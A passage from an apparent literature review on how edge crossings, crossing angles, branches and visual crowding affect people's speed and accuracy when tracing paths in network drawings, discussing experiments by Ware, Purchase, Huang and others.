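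The growth-cone model, which explains the window by the different sizes of neurons' receptive fields, also predicts a constant speed, even though receptive fields get larger away from the point of gaze. Jeurissen and colleagues give the example of a bar 2 degrees wide. At 2 degrees from gaze, attention would spread fastest through neurons in V4, one of the later visual areas. At 10 degrees, it would spread fastest through the primary visual cortex, where receptive fields are smaller. Neurons with adjoining receptive fields are about equally far apart in both areas, so each step should take about the same time and cover about the same length of bar.

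Among cortical areas, the primary visual cortex has the smallest receptive fields. Far enough from gaze, even these will be wider than the gap between the lines, and the person will have to move their eyes. The growth-cone model therefore seems to predict that tracing speed stays constant up to some distance from gaze and that tracing then stops, whereas crowding should make tracing gradually harder with distance.

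The accounts also differ on how far a person can follow a line in one glance. According to Jeurissen and colleagues, people typically move their eyes every 200 to 300 milliseconds, and each step of the growth cone took 22 to 31 milliseconds in their experiments. That leaves time for about ten steps. Between lines 4.4 millimetres apart, the window can be 8.7 millimetres wide, so ten steps would cover almost nine centimetres. On the crowding account, the lines become hard to separate between one and three centimetres from gaze. Nine centimetres is an upper limit, because people need some of the time to plan the next eye movement and receptive fields may become too large before that distance. Even so, an eye-tracking experiment could probably detect the difference.

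The experiments so far don't settle which account is right. In the wedge experiment, Jeurissen and colleagues had people look at the narrow end, and the wedge widened roughly in proportion to the distance from there. The space around the middle of the wedge therefore grew about as fast as Bouma's rule requires, so both accounts predict that people can follow the wedge outwards. In a better test, people would keep their eyes still and trace equally long stretches of parallel lines at different distances from where they are looking.

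Another difference is the effect of additional lines. Only the nearest line should affect the size of the window, but Kurzawski and colleagues cite evidence that crowding gets worse with more neighbours, and Strasburger points to an experiment in which four neighbours interfered more than two. If this holds for long lines, an edge in the middle of a bundle should be harder to follow than an edge with a single neighbour at the same distance.

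Crowding does not explain everything that the window account explains. In the first curve-tracing experiments, people took longer to trace longer stretches of curve even though the far cross was always the same distance from the point of gaze. Crowding limits what people can separate in peripheral vision, but it isn't a process for following a line, so it doesn't by itself explain the extra time. It seems likely that both accounts are partly right and that crowding limits how far ahead people can trace before they have to move their eyes.

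### Looking ahead to the wrong line

People seem to look ahead along a path before moving their eyes. Semizer and colleagues describe a 2000 experiment by Crowe and colleagues in which an eye tracker recorded people's gaze as they solved mazes. People looked at a spot for longer when the path to the next spot had more turns, which suggests that they could see some of the path beyond the point of gaze.

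Looking ahead could cause a wrong-edge error when the lines ahead are crowded. In the four-node network described earlier, the two edges start one centimetre apart and cross after ten centimetres. For a reader looking at A, Bouma's rule predicts that the edges start to interfere with each other about 1.7 centimetres along, or about 3.8 centimetres with the smaller fraction for tangential neighbours. Either way, the edges become hard to tell apart long before they cross.

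The error could then happen like this:

1. The reader looks at A and moves their eyes to a point eight centimetres along the edge. The two edges are only two millimetres apart there, and from A the reader can't tell which is which.
2. The reader's gaze lands on the edge from B.
3. Crowding now weakens or disappears, because the reader is looking straight at the line. It looks clear, and the only local sign of the mistake is that it slopes slightly up instead of down.
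4. The reader follows this edge correctly through the crossing and arrives at C.

Readers who switch lines at the crossing also answer C. An experimenter who saw only this reader's answer could therefore attribute to the crossing an error that this reader made two centimetres before it.

Such errors may be uncommon on straight edges. Eye movements tend to land too near or too far more often than off to the side, and a reader looking along a straight edge who misses in this way is still on that edge. The risk should be greater when the reader looks at a bundle of edges from the side, since landing a little short could put their gaze on a neighbouring edge.

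The evidence for the separate steps is uneven. *Interaction between stimulus contrast and pre-saccadic crowding* cites earlier findings that crowding affects where eye movements land, and notes that looking directly at a crowded object reduces or removes the crowding. *Saccades Follow Perception When Judging Location* suggests that objects beside a target may have shifted where people's eyes landed, but the study could not show whether crowding was responsible because it did not vary how similar the objects were to the target.

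Readers face a similar task when they move their eyes from the end of one line of text to the start of the next, which is often more than 50 characters away. *The role of visual crowding in eye movements during reading* describes an experiment by Kubota in which fewer of these movements fell short when the lines were farther apart. According to the paper, however, this and similar findings rest on coarse measurements or on visual inspection of eye-movement patterns. A movement can also fall short without landing on the wrong line.

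None of these experiments shows directly that crowding makes people land on the wrong line and follow it to the wrong end. To show that, researchers would need to track participants' gaze as they trace one of several lines, vary the gaps between the lines, and record which endpoint participants report. If crowding is the cause, participants' gaze should switch lines during long eye movements, mostly when the gap at the landing point is small relative to the length of the movement. If the cause is instead a second line entering the processing window, participants should switch where the lines are closest, possibly while their eyes are still.

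## The cost of each crossing in a shortest-path task

Experiments with separate curves or with mazes can't show how much a crossing delays a reader, because the lines in them don't cross. Ware, Purchase and colleagues estimated that delay for network drawings in *Cognitive measurements of graph aesthetics* (2002). They asked 43 students for the length of the shortest path between two marked nodes. Each drawing had 42 nodes, and the shortest paths were three, four or five edges long. A computer placed the nodes with a spring layout, in which edges pull connected nodes together like springs and all nodes push each other apart.

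The students answered correctly 93 percent of the time. The researchers analysed 137 drawings and used only the times for correct answers, so their results show how long people take to read a drawing successfully but not which drawings misled them. Leaving out the wrong answers may also have understated how much crossings slow people down, if people who got lost at a crossing were more likely to answer wrongly.

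### What one crossing adds

Ware and colleagues used linear regression, which finds the weights that best predict one quantity from a sum of several others. For the response time in seconds, the result was:

time = −4.970 + 1.390 × path length + 0.01699 × bend + 0.654 × crossings + 0.295 × branches

Path length is the number of edges on the shortest path. Bend is the total number of degrees by which the path turns away from a straight line at the nodes along it. Crossings are only those on the shortest path. Branches are the other edges that leave the nodes on the path. Each weight estimates the effect of one property when the other three stay the same, so each crossing on the path adds about two thirds of a second.

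For example, a path might have four edges, a total bend of 90 degrees and four branches. These are the predicted times with five crossings on the path and with one:

| Part of the formula | Five crossings | One crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −4.97 | −4.97 |
| Path length (4 × 1.390) | 5.56 | 5.56 |
| Bend (90 × 0.01699) | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Crossings (5 or 1 × 0.654) | 3.27 | 0.65 |
| Branches (4 × 0.295) | 1.18 | 1.18 |
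| Predicted time in seconds | 6.6 | 4.0 |

Removing four crossings saves 2.6 seconds, or about 40 percent of the time.

The negative constant is the time the formula gives when all four properties are zero, which cannot happen because every path has at least one edge. The formula describes paths like those in the experiment. It gives an impossible −0.8 seconds for a three-edge path that is perfectly straight and has no crossings or branches, but a spring layout would rarely produce such a path.

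The constant could also be negative because time rises more steeply as paths get longer. If two edges led onward from every node, a reader would have 8 chains of three edges to check, 16 chains of four and 32 chains of five. A straight line fitted to a curve that steepens like this falls below zero when extended back to very short paths. We can't tell from the formula whether this happened.

A designer can change the bend and the crossings on a path by changing the layout, but the network fixes the length of the shortest path and the number of branches along it. According to the weights, each crossing adds about as much time as 38 degrees of bend. A new layout that removes two crossings from a path but adds 100 degrees of bend would save 1.3 seconds and add 1.7, making the path slightly slower to read.

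Ware and colleagues argue that designers had neglected how much a path bends. People tend to see a line as continuing in the same direction, which psychologists call good continuity. This probably helps readers at a crossing, where the traced edge goes straight on. At a node where the path turns, the same tendency can lead them onto another edge that lies straighter ahead.

These estimates are rough because the drawings compared in a regression differ in several ways at once. Part of the delay attributed to each crossing may come from something that usually accompanies crossings. For example, a path with many crossings probably also runs through a busy part of the drawing, where nearby edges that don't cross the path also slow the reader.

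A delay of two thirds of a second is also easy to miss in a small experiment. Huang reports that in the earlier test, with networks of at most 11 nodes, participants worked with five pairs of drawings, each pair having one drawing with crossings and one without. The crossings slowed people significantly in only one pair. The paths in that test had at most three edges, which limited how much the crossings could add up.

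### Branches as distractors

Each branch adds 0.295 seconds, a little less than half the time a crossing adds. A person who follows a branch has to come back and try another edge, but has not misread a line.

The formula gives every branch the same weight regardless of its direction, which is probably wrong. Huang's participants tended to search first along edges that headed towards the target, so a branch pointing that way should delay people more than one pointing back. If only half of the branches in the example slowed the reader, each would add about 0.6 seconds, almost as much as a crossing.

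Huang illustrates this with two drawings of one small network. Both have the same number of branches, but in the second some nodes have moved so that more edges point towards the target. Huang expects the path to be harder to find in the second drawing. If so, a designer who can't reduce the number of branches can still reduce their effect by turning them away from the places readers are likely to look for. Huang had not yet tested this with a controlled comparison.

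### Edges that pass under nodes

Ware and colleagues removed seven drawings from the analysis, about one for every twenty they kept, because an edge passed under a node and looked like two edges attached to it. This false attachment could make people see branches that did not exist. It happened by accident in drawings that a standard layout method had produced.

If the edge from A to D in the earlier example passes under F, the reader sees one line from A to F and another from F to D. The only sign that they are a single edge is that they line up, but two separate edges that meet at a node can line up too.

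The reader now believes in two connections that the network does not contain and has missed the one that it does. If the edges show which parts of a computer program use which other parts, A uses D directly, but the reader concludes that A uses F and F uses D. Someone deciding whether to delete F could act on this misread dependency, expecting the deletion to break A although A does not depend on F.

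The mistake is hard to notice because A does depend on D, and the reader who traces from A arrives at D as expected, with only the step in between wrong.

Looking closely also helps less with false attachment than with wrong-edge errors. At a crossing, both lines are fully visible, so a careful reader can usually work out which way each one goes, but when a node covers an edge, a closer look reveals nothing new. The problem is worse in a shortest-path task because a false attachment can create a shortcut. If the real path from A to F has four edges, a reader who sees A joined to F will confidently answer one, probably faster than usual.

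Removing the seven drawings made sense for an experiment on response times, because the question had no clear answer in them. But as a result, the formula doesn't account for false attachment. A designer who used it to choose between two layouts could pick the one with fewer crossings and less bend even if an edge in it runs under a node. The layout method has to prevent false attachment separately, for instance by moving the node or drawing a halo around it, as Dawson did.

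### Two measures that dropped out

Ware and colleagues also measured the average angle of the crossings and the total number of crossings in the drawing. Neither improved the prediction enough to stay in the formula.

The average crossing angle didn't help to predict time in these drawings, which is surprising because lines that cross sharply stay close together for longer. But a path with one very sharp crossing can have the same average as a path with none. Crossings at 10, 85 and 85 degrees average 60 degrees, and so do three crossings at 60 degrees. If one very sharp crossing causes most of the trouble, the average will predict time poorly, so this result doesn't settle whether a particular sharp crossing slows people down.

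Drawings with more crossings overall tend to have more on any given path. When two measures are correlated like this, regression often keeps only the better predictor, so the total number of crossings could still be related to response time on its own. The analysis suggests that once we know how many edges cross the shortest path, counting the crossings elsewhere does little to improve predictions of response time.

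### Crossings on the path and crossings elsewhere

Two other experiments seem to suggest that the whole drawing matters. Purchase's *Which Aesthetic Has the Greatest Effect on Human Understanding?* (1997) reports a test in which 55 computer science students read ten drawings of the same network, which had 16 nodes and 28 edges. Each of the five pairs of drawings contrasted a high and a low value of one property of the whole drawing, while the other properties stayed within set limits.

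For each drawing, the students answered three questions about pairs of highlighted nodes. One asked for the length of the shortest path between the two nodes. The others asked for the smallest number of nodes, and the smallest number of edges, that someone would have to remove to leave no path between them. These are the average numbers of errors out of three, and the average total times for the three questions, presumably in seconds:

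| Property | Errors, easier drawing | Errors, harder drawing | Time, easier drawing | Time, harder drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few or many crossings | 0.29 | 0.80 | 66.39 | 139.78 |
| Few or many bends in the edges | 0.24 | 0.53 | 67.18 | 81.40 |
| Wide or narrow angles between edges at a node | 0.36 | 0.38 | 76.55 | 68.17 |
| Nodes and edges on a grid or off it | 0.36 | 0.36 | 71.37 | 76.71 |
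| More or less symmetry | 0.29 | 0.31 | 55.58 | 67.74 |

("Easier" and "harder" are what designers would expect. The bends here are corners within a single edge, whereas the bend in the regression is the turning of a path at its nodes.)

People got about 27 percent of the questions wrong when there were many crossings, compared with 10 percent when there were few, and took more than twice as long. Crossings were the only property that significantly affected both errors and time. Bends increased errors, but their effect on time did not reach the threshold that Purchase had set. Symmetry reduced time but not errors.

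The two drawings in the crossings pair also differed in other ways, but those differences can't easily explain the result. The drawing with many crossings was more symmetrical and had slightly fewer bends, which should have helped people. Its edges met at narrower angles at the nodes, but a much larger difference in those angles had no significant effect in the pair of drawings designed to test it.

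This is strong evidence that crossings matter, and better evidence about errors than the regression, which left out wrong answers. It does not show whether crossings away from the path matter, because Purchase varied the number of crossings in the whole drawing without separating out those on the shortest path. Drawings with more crossings overall probably had more on that path too.

The questions also depended on more of the drawing than the shortest path. To work out how many nodes must be removed to separate two others, a reader has to find every route between them, because removing one node is not enough if two routes have no node in common. A crossing on any of these routes can cause a mistake, even if it is not on the shortest path. Two of the three questions were of this kind, and the published times add all three together, so we can't tell how much longer the shortest-path question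 took by itself. In a network of only 16 nodes, a path of up to five edges and the routes around it take up much of the drawing anyway.

In a 2002 experiment that Huang describes, Körner and Albert found more direct evidence that crossings anywhere in a drawing can slow people down. They used hierarchical drawings of ordered sets, which are collections in which some items rank above others. They varied the crossings, the slopes of the edges and the number of levels, and crossings affected response time most. People responded more slowly to drawings with crossings, whether or not the crossings involved the items in the question. Körner and Albert attributed this to the "general disarrangement present in crossed drawings", and suspected that crossings draw attention early in visual processing.

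Huang points out two differences between Körner and Albert's experiment and the one by Ware and colleagues. Körner and Albert's participants had to reason about an order, whereas the others only had to find a path. Körner and Albert also did not highlight the two nodes in advance, so participants had to find them first. If crossings catch the eye during that search, then crossings anywhere in the diagram could slow people down.

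Huang tested the second explanation, that crossings interfere with finding the nodes, by giving the same sixteen people the same drawings with and without highlighted nodes. In the eye-movement videos, crossings did not seem to distract people while they looked for the nodes. The times do not fit the explanation either. Without highlighting, the median time for a drawing with 12 crossings rose from 13.33 to 21.91 seconds, while the median for a drawing of the same network with 37 crossings fell from 16.07 to 15.12 seconds. If crossings interfered with finding the nodes, the time should have risen more for the drawing with 37 crossings.

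However, when Huang asked people to find the node with the most connections, they took a median of 23.22 seconds on the drawing whose marked path had small-angle crossings and 16.37 seconds on the one whose path had none. They got a quarter of the answers wrong on the first drawing and none wrong on the second. Huang attributes the difference to narrow angles between the edges at the nodes, which make the edges hard to count. That is plausible because the task required counting edges, but the drawings differed in both their crossings and their node angles, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

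Körner's own later work gives little support to the idea that crossings disrupt the search for nodes. *Eye movements reveal distinct search and reasoning processes in comprehension* (Körner, 2011) describes three experiments in which people searched for two nodes in hierarchical drawings, judged the relation between them, or did both. The properties of the drawing had little effect on the search, but crossing lines did affect the judgement, which usually came as a separate stage after the search.

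*Eye Movements Indicate the Temporal Organisation of Information Processing in Graph Comprehension* (2014) tested whether people find the two nodes before they work out how the nodes are connected. In one experiment, the researchers covered the drawing once a person had found both nodes, and understanding dropped sharply. In another, they secretly changed the relation between the nodes at that point, and most answers matched the new relation. People had apparently not worked out the connection while looking for the nodes, so crossings should cause trouble mainly afterwards, when people start following lines.

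The remaining explanation is the difference in what people had to work out. To check whether one item ranks above another, a reader may have to follow several lines upwards before finding the right one or deciding that there is none. Crossings on any of those lines can cause delays, even when the lines that settle the answer have no crossings. If so, Körner and Albert's participants were slowed by crossings on lines they had followed and abandoned, and the rest of the drawing need not have affected them.

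The same thing should happen to some extent in a shortest-path task, because people rarely go straight to the right path. The regression does not include crossings on wrong turns. Dawson predicted difficulty slightly better by including likely wrong turns, which suggests that crossings on them may also make the task harder.

Huang's drawings with 12 and 37 crossings allow a nearly direct comparison, because the shortest path has three crossings in both. When the nodes were highlighted, the extra crossings elsewhere did not slow people significantly or lead to more errors. This fits Ware and colleagues' view, but comparing one pair of drawings could easily fail to reveal a moderate effect, and moving the nodes changed more than the number of crossings.

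It therefore seems that the more of the drawing a question makes people search, the farther from the path a crossing can be and still matter. To tell whether two particular nodes share an edge, people need only that edge to be clear. But to be sure that no route connects the nodes, they have to follow every edge that might lead from one to the other, and a mistake at any crossing along the way could give the wrong answer.

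## Crossing angle: sharp crossings and closely spaced lines

Ware and colleagues' formula gives every crossing on a path the same weight, whether the lines meet at 90 degrees or at 10. But people in Huang's eye-tracking study passed smoothly through some crossings and looked back and forth at others. Huang and several co-authors investigated why in a series of experiments between 2005 and 2014, and found that people take longer to follow a path when other edges cross it at small angles. It is less clear whether the cause is the angle or the closeness of the lines, and there is little evidence that sharp crossings lead to wrong answers.

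### Why a sharp crossing might be confusing

In the four-node example, a reader tracing the edge from A reaches a crossing where one line continues straight to D and the other slopes upwards to C, at just under 6 degrees to the first. Good continuity, also called good continuation, favours the straight path to D. But this only helps a reader who can judge the direction of the line to within about 3 degrees, because a larger error can make the line to C look straighter. The two exits are harder to tell apart when the crossing is sharper. At a right-angled crossing, the reader could be wrong by almost 45 degrees and still choose correctly.

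Dawson found that people rely heavily on direction, although at nodes rather than at crossings. In one drawing, the shortest path turned at a node, and another edge continued straight on from the edge people had just followed. Some participants took the straight edge and missed the shortest path. People also tended to abandon a path at the first node past the target, but they often carried on if the next edge ran straight on from the last one. They were following real edges in both cases, so they had not misread a line. Readers depend on the same tendency at a sharp crossing, where the lines leading out differ much less in direction.

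Another proposed cause is the coarse tuning of neurons in the visual cortex. Many of these neurons respond most strongly to lines of one orientation, but they also respond to lines tilted slightly away from it. *Larger crossing angles make graphs easier to read* (Huang, Eades and Hong, 2014) credits Ware and colleagues with suggesting that, because of this, sharp crossings could be more confusing than nearly right-angled ones when people have to take in a picture quickly.

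Suppose a neuron's response falls along a bell curve as a line tilts away from the neuron's preferred orientation, reaching half its maximum at 20 degrees. A neuron that prefers the traced line's orientation would respond 84 percent as strongly to a line that crosses the traced line at 10 degrees, but only 6 percent as strongly to one that crosses at 40 degrees. At 10 degrees, the two lines excite nearly the same neurons, which gives the visual system little information about which piece belongs to which line.

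Lines that cross sharply also stay close together for longer. At a distance t from the crossing, measured along one line, the other line is t × sin θ away, where θ is the crossing angle. The lines are therefore within a distance d of each other for d / sin θ on each side of the crossing. These are the results for a distance of 5 pixels, with the responses of the imaginary neuron:

| Crossing angle | Length on each side within 5 pixels of the other line | Response to the crossing line, compared with the traced line |
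|---|---|---|
| 90 degrees | 5 pixels | 0% |
| 70 degrees | 5 pixels | 0% |
| 50 degrees | 7 pixels | 1% |
| 30 degrees | 10 pixels | 21% |
| 20 degrees | 15 pixels | 50% |
| 10 degrees | 29 pixels | 84% |

Both columns hardly change between 90 and 50 degrees, then rise steeply at smaller angles. We therefore can't determine which explanation is right from an experiment that finds tracing problems only at small angles.

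The closeness of the lines could by itself slow people down. In the curve-tracing experiments, a nearby line slowed people even when it never crossed theirs, and the window account predicts that steps get smaller as the window nears a crossing. Each time the distance to the crossing halves, the window takes about two steps at 10 degrees and about a third of a step at 90 degrees.

Going from 80 pixels before the crossing to 5 pixels before it halves the distance four times, and leaving the crossing on the other side takes as many steps as approaching it. The total is about 16 steps at 10 degrees and 3 at 90. At 22 milliseconds per step, the estimate from the experiment with wedges, the sharp crossing would take about 0.35 seconds and the right-angled one 0.06. The difference of 0.29 seconds is rough, since it leaves out the last 5 pixels and the choice of exit.

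### Eye movements at crossings

Huang first used the small networks mentioned earlier to test whether crossings delay people at all. Thirteen postgraduate students looked at social networks, such as the business ties between families in Renaissance Florence. Huang excluded one student's results because that student had used the mouse to follow the lines.

In one pair of drawings, people took 0.87 seconds less on average when the shortest path had eight crossings than when it had none. The difference was not statistically significant, but the eye-movement videos suggest that where people started mattered more than the crossings. Most people started from the marked node at the top or on the left. In the drawing without crossings, the starting node had four edges, which people spent time trying. In the drawing with eight crossings, it had only one edge, which led to a neighbour of the target.

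Huang thought crossings had so little effect either because most were close to right angles or because the networks were so small. The second study, with sixteen people, used a larger network and varied the crossing angle.

The path between the two marked nodes was six edges long and kept the same shape in all three drawings of that network. Only the unrelated edges around it moved. The constant shape was useful because Ware and colleagues had found that people need more time when a path bends. The median time to find the path was about twice as long with crossings near 90 degrees as without any, and it about doubled again with sharp crossings. Nobody got the path wrong. When Huang did not highlight the two nodes, so that people had to find them first, the times were 9.5 seconds without crossings, 16.3 with crossings near 90 degrees and 33.6 with sharp ones, again without errors.

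In the sharp drawing, many of the back-and-forth eye movements were on one edge of the path, where people's eyes also moved slowest. This is the most direct evidence that the sharp crossings themselves caused trouble, because the times cover the whole task and can't show where the delay occurred.

People took 14.7 seconds longer with the sharp drawing than with the near-right angles. The sharp drawing's additional crossings could explain part of this delay. But if each crossing adds about two thirds of a second, as in the formula by Ware and colleagues, the whole delay would require about 22 more crossings, or nearly four on each edge of the path. Slower tracing beside the crossing lines can't easily explain the delay either, because at 0.29 seconds per crossing, the path would need about fifty sharp crossings. People probably spent much of the extra time checking where the lines went.

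Some participants' comments are consistent with this. One wrote that crossings "force me to focus harder", and another that they helped concentration. Participants were told to answer as quickly as possible without giving up accuracy, so anyone unsure at a crossing had good reason to look again. A reader in more of a hurry might have followed the first line that seemed right.

### Branches that head towards the target

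In the second study, people searching for a path gave wrong answers only with the other network, in which several paths connected the marked nodes. Huang's geometric-path tendency, the pull towards the straight line between the nodes, may have contributed to these errors. But the drawings also differed in other ways, so this explanation needed a separate test.

Huang and Eades (2009) report two such tests in *A graph reading behavior*, and Huang (2015) gives some of the details in *Developing aesthetics for graph drawing based on eye tracking*. In the first test, two separate paths joined the marked nodes, and people followed the path closer to the straight line between the nodes 75 percent of the time. We would expect about 50 percent if the path's position had made no difference.

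For the second test, the researchers drew each network twice, with dead-end branches pointing towards the target in one drawing and away from it in the other. People were slower and made more errors when the branches pointed towards the target. The network was the same in both drawings, so the number of branches can't explain the difference. The formula by Ware and colleagues should therefore not give every branch the same weight.

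A dead end never reaches the target, so someone who reads all its lines correctly can't mistake it for a shorter route. People who answered wrongly may have lost count when they turned back, or given up after several failed attempts and guessed. Some may have switched to another line at a crossing and reached the target that way, but we can't tell from the error rate alone.

People's tendency to follow edges near the straight line to the target has limits. Dawson describes a drawing in which most people did not start with the edge closest to that line. This edge left the node at nearly 90 degrees to the line, so following it would have brought them little closer to the target. Dawson attributes their choice to this large angle.

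The pull also complicates any test of crossing angles. An experimenter who moves nodes to make the crossings sharper also turns the edges attached to those nodes, and some of them may then point towards the target. Using a path without branches makes the effect of the angle easier to measure.

### One path crossed at different angles

Huang, Hong and Eades tested the effect of crossing angle in a controlled experiment first reported in 2008. They made sixteen networks, each with a single path of four to seven edges and some separate, parallel edges to cross it. They drew each network in seven versions. One had no crossings, and in each of the other six the parallel edges crossed the path at a different angle, up to 90 degrees. The path had the same shape in all seven. Twenty-two people followed the path from one end to the other and counted its edges.

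People took longer when the crossing angle was smaller. According to Huang's 2015 account, the relation between time and angle had a linear and a quadratic component, so a ten-degree change mattered more in some parts of the range than in others. Crossings at 70 degrees or more were equivalent to no crossings.

An ordinary significance test can't establish that two conditions are equivalent, because a small experiment may fail to detect a difference. Huang and colleagues introduced equivalence testing to research on network drawings. This method tests whether the difference between two conditions is smaller than a margin the researchers consider unimportant, so the result depends on the margin they choose. A half-second delay might be unimportant in an experiment where people take ten seconds, but it would add up on a path with twenty crossings.

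This may partly explain why the result seems to conflict with the eye-tracking study, in which crossings near 90 degrees more than doubled the time. The eye-tracking study had only one drawing for each condition, so something peculiar to that drawing could have caused the delay. It also set a different task. In the controlled experiment people only had to follow a path, but in the eye-tracking study they had to search for the shortest path, not knowing that there was only one. A crossing may slow people more when they are also looking for other routes. The controlled experiment used sixteen networks, so it is the better evidence on angle, but it doesn't show that right-angled crossings are harmless in every task.

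### How spacing changes with the angle

In *Exploring the Relative Importance of Crossing Number and Crossing Angle* (2010), Huang and Huang pointed out a flaw in the controlled experiment. When the crossing angle was smaller, the parallel edges were also closer together. Close edges make a path harder to follow, so the spacing could have caused some of the delay.

The problem follows from the geometry. If parallel edges cross a path at points that are a distance s apart, the gap between neighbouring edges is s × sin θ. For crossings every 40 pixels along the path, that gives the following distances:

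| Crossing angle | Gap between neighbouring parallel edges | Greatest distance from the path to the nearest of them, between two crossings |
|---|---|---|
| 90 degrees | 40 pixels | 20 pixels |
| 50 degrees | 31 pixels | 15 pixels |
| 30 degrees | 20 pixels | 10 pixels |
| 10 degrees | 7 pixels | 3.5 pixels |

At 90 degrees, a person following the path has clear space between crossings, whereas at 10 degrees the path stays within 3.5 pixels of another line until the crossings end. Based on the curve-tracing experiments, we would expect slower reading at 10 degrees even if orientation tuning and good continuation played no part.

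For straight, parallel edges, the crossing angle and the number of crossings per centimetre together determine the gap between the edges, so the experimenters could not have removed the problem just by moving the edges apart. To keep a gap of 40 pixels at 10 degrees, the crossings would have to be 230 pixels apart along the path. A path edge 460 pixels long would then have room for about two crossings, compared with eleven or twelve at the original spacing, and people might be faster because there were fewer crossings. A longer path would have room for more crossings but would also take longer to follow.

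One solution is to let only one edge cross each edge of the path. With no neighbouring parallel edges, the experimenter can change the crossing angle without also changing the spacing. If people still slow down at sharp crossings, close spacing can't be the only cause.

This would leave another kind of closeness, between the path and the edge that crosses it. When the lines are straight and of the same length, a smaller crossing angle keeps the edge near the path over a greater distance. An experimenter could separate the effects of angle and closeness by using crossing edges that end soon after the crossing, or curved ones that cross at a small angle and then bend away. These changes should make people faster if the delay depends on how far the lines run close together, but should make little difference if it depends on the angle at the crossing.

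A designer who only wants people to read a drawing faster may not need to know whether crossing angle or line spacing slows them down, because turning a straight edge to cross at a larger angle also moves it away from the path sooner. The distinction matters when one can change without the other. For example, two lines that converge and run side by side without crossing have no crossing angle, but may still be hard to tell apart.

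### Two hundred automatically drawn networks

Huang and Huang did not try to control the spacing in their own experiment. They argued that changing one property of a drawing nearly always changes others, and they wanted drawings closer to those people normally see. They generated 200 random networks with 10 to 50 nodes and drew them with a spring layout. Thirty-two students looked for the shortest path between two marked nodes in these drawings. Each marked pair had only one shortest path, which was three to six edges long.

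For each drawing, Huang and Huang calculated the total number of crossings and the average crossing angle. After every answer, the students also rated their mental effort from 1 to 9. These are the correlations, in which 0 means no linear relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one:

| | Average crossing angle | Number of crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | −0.43 | 0.59 |
| Share of correct answers | 0.31 | −0.34 |
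| Mental effort | −0.52 | 0.64 |

When crossing angles were larger, people answered faster and more accurately, and felt they needed less effort. But drawings with larger angles also tended to have fewer crossings, so the correlations can't separate the effects of the two. Huang and Huang therefore entered both into a regression.

Each additional crossing in the drawing then added 0.21 seconds, and the effect of angle on time was no longer significant. People needed an estimated 0.11 seconds less for every additional degree, with a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, from about 0.28 seconds less to 0.06 seconds more. For two drawings that differ by 20 degrees, the interval runs from about five and a half seconds faster to one second slower. The regression therefore doesn't establish whether angle affects time, and the effect could be quite large.

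The study was also unlikely to find an effect of crossing angle. The average angle in most drawings was between about 60 and 80 degrees, because spring layouts tend to produce large crossing angles. Huang and Huang point out that angle had the least effect in this range in the controlled experiment. The average also included all the crossings in the drawing, although many were far from the path. Ware and colleagues used a spring layout too, which may be another reason the average angle did not help predict time in their experiment.

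Angle and the number of crossings together explained 14 percent of the variation between drawings in the share of correct answers, compared with 38 percent of the variation in time taken. The number of crossings had a significant effect on accuracy. Huang and Huang also report a significant effect of angle, but it was borderline. Its t value, which measures how large an estimate is relative to its uncertainty, was 1.96, just below the usual significance threshold of about 1.97 for 200 drawings.

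Crossing angle had a clearer effect on mental effort, and it remained significant after controlling for the number of crossings (t = −2.67). People may have noticed that sharp crossings were harder even in drawings where their times did not differ reliably, but effort ratings can also reflect what people think a difficult drawing looks like.

Huang and Huang attribute to angle about 38 percent of the variation that their regressions explain, and the rest to the number of crossings. These shares are averages over time, accuracy, effort and a score that combines all three. *Exploring the relative importance of number of edge crossings* (2011), the journal version of the study, attributes only about 17 percent to angle for time, effort and the combined score. The figures probably differ partly because the second leaves out accuracy, on which angle and the number of crossings had more similar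 effects. There is also no single correct way to divide the variation that two correlated properties share. Neither percentage reliably shows how much a designer would gain by enlarging the angles.

Part of the estimated 0.21 seconds per crossing may be due to network size. The drawings contained networks of very different sizes, and larger networks usually have more crossings as well as more edges to search. All the networks used by Ware and colleagues had 42 nodes, which could explain why they found no additional effect of the total number of crossings. Huang and Huang mention the difference in size but leave open whether it caused the difference in results.

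### The sharpest crossing on the path

An average can hide a single very sharp crossing, so the way researchers score the crossing angles in a drawing matters. Huang and colleagues compared four scoring methods in the second experiment of their 2014 paper. Thirty-seven people looked for the shortest path between two marked nodes in drawings of real-world networks, and they did worse when crossing angles were smaller. The smallest angle predicted performance better than the average did, and the smallest angle on the shortest path predicted it best.

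This fits the idea that one or two difficult places slow people down, and with the eye-tracking videos, in which people had most trouble on a single edge. The researchers suspected that the average might matter more for other kinds of tasks.

However, a path's smallest crossing angle partly depends on how many crossings it has, because each extra crossing makes it more likely that at least one is very sharp. If crossing angles were spread evenly between 0 and 90 degrees, the smallest angle would average 45 degrees for paths with one crossing, 30 degrees with two, 15 with five and 10 with eight. The average of all the crossing angles would stay at 45 degrees however many crossings the paths had.

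Even if the crossing angle had no effect, the smallest angle on a path could predict performance better than the average angle, because it reflects the number of crossings on the path. *Larger crossing angles make graphs easier to read* reports simple regressions for this experiment, which test one measure at a time and don't hold the number of crossings constant. A stricter test would compare paths with the same number of crossings but different smallest angles.

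Huang and colleagues present the two experiments as a two-step approach, in which researchers first test a property in drawings made for the purpose and then check whether it also matters in ordinary ones. The agreement between the steps makes it more likely that sharp crossings slow people down in ordinary drawings, but it doesn't help separate the effect of angle from that of spacing. Straight edges that cross at small angles stay close together for longer in ordinary drawings too, and bundles of such edges are often tightly packed.

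### Slower reading and wrong answers

The evidence is fairly strong that people take longer to respond when lines cross at smaller angles. They were slower in the controlled experiment, and the eye-tracking videos show them hesitating at the crossings. The cause could be the angle, the closeness of the lines or both, since no experiment in the series varied one without the other.

The evidence on errors is much weaker. In the eye-tracking drawing with sharp crossings, nobody made an error when searching for the path, but the edges that crossed it could not have led anyone to the target. The controlled experiment also used separate edges to cross the path, so people who switched lines would probably have noticed when they arrived somewhere unexpected. Huang and Huang describe its result only in terms of time. The main remaining evidence is their own correlation between crossing angle and accuracy,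 which was modest by itself and borderline once they accounted for the number of crossings.

Even that correlation does not show that people followed the wrong line. Drawings with smaller angles had more crossings and were probably harder to search, so people may have chosen longer routes or miscounted. The controlled test with dead-end branches is better evidence of a cause of wrong answers, but a branch can mislead people without their misreading any line.

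Readers may still make errors at sharp crossings, despite the lack of evidence that they do. Ware and colleagues expected confusion when people have to process a picture rapidly. These experiments asked people to be accurate as well as fast, so much of the difficulty would appear as extra time rather than as errors. People who skim a diagram, or who see no reason to doubt the line they are following, may not make the same effort.

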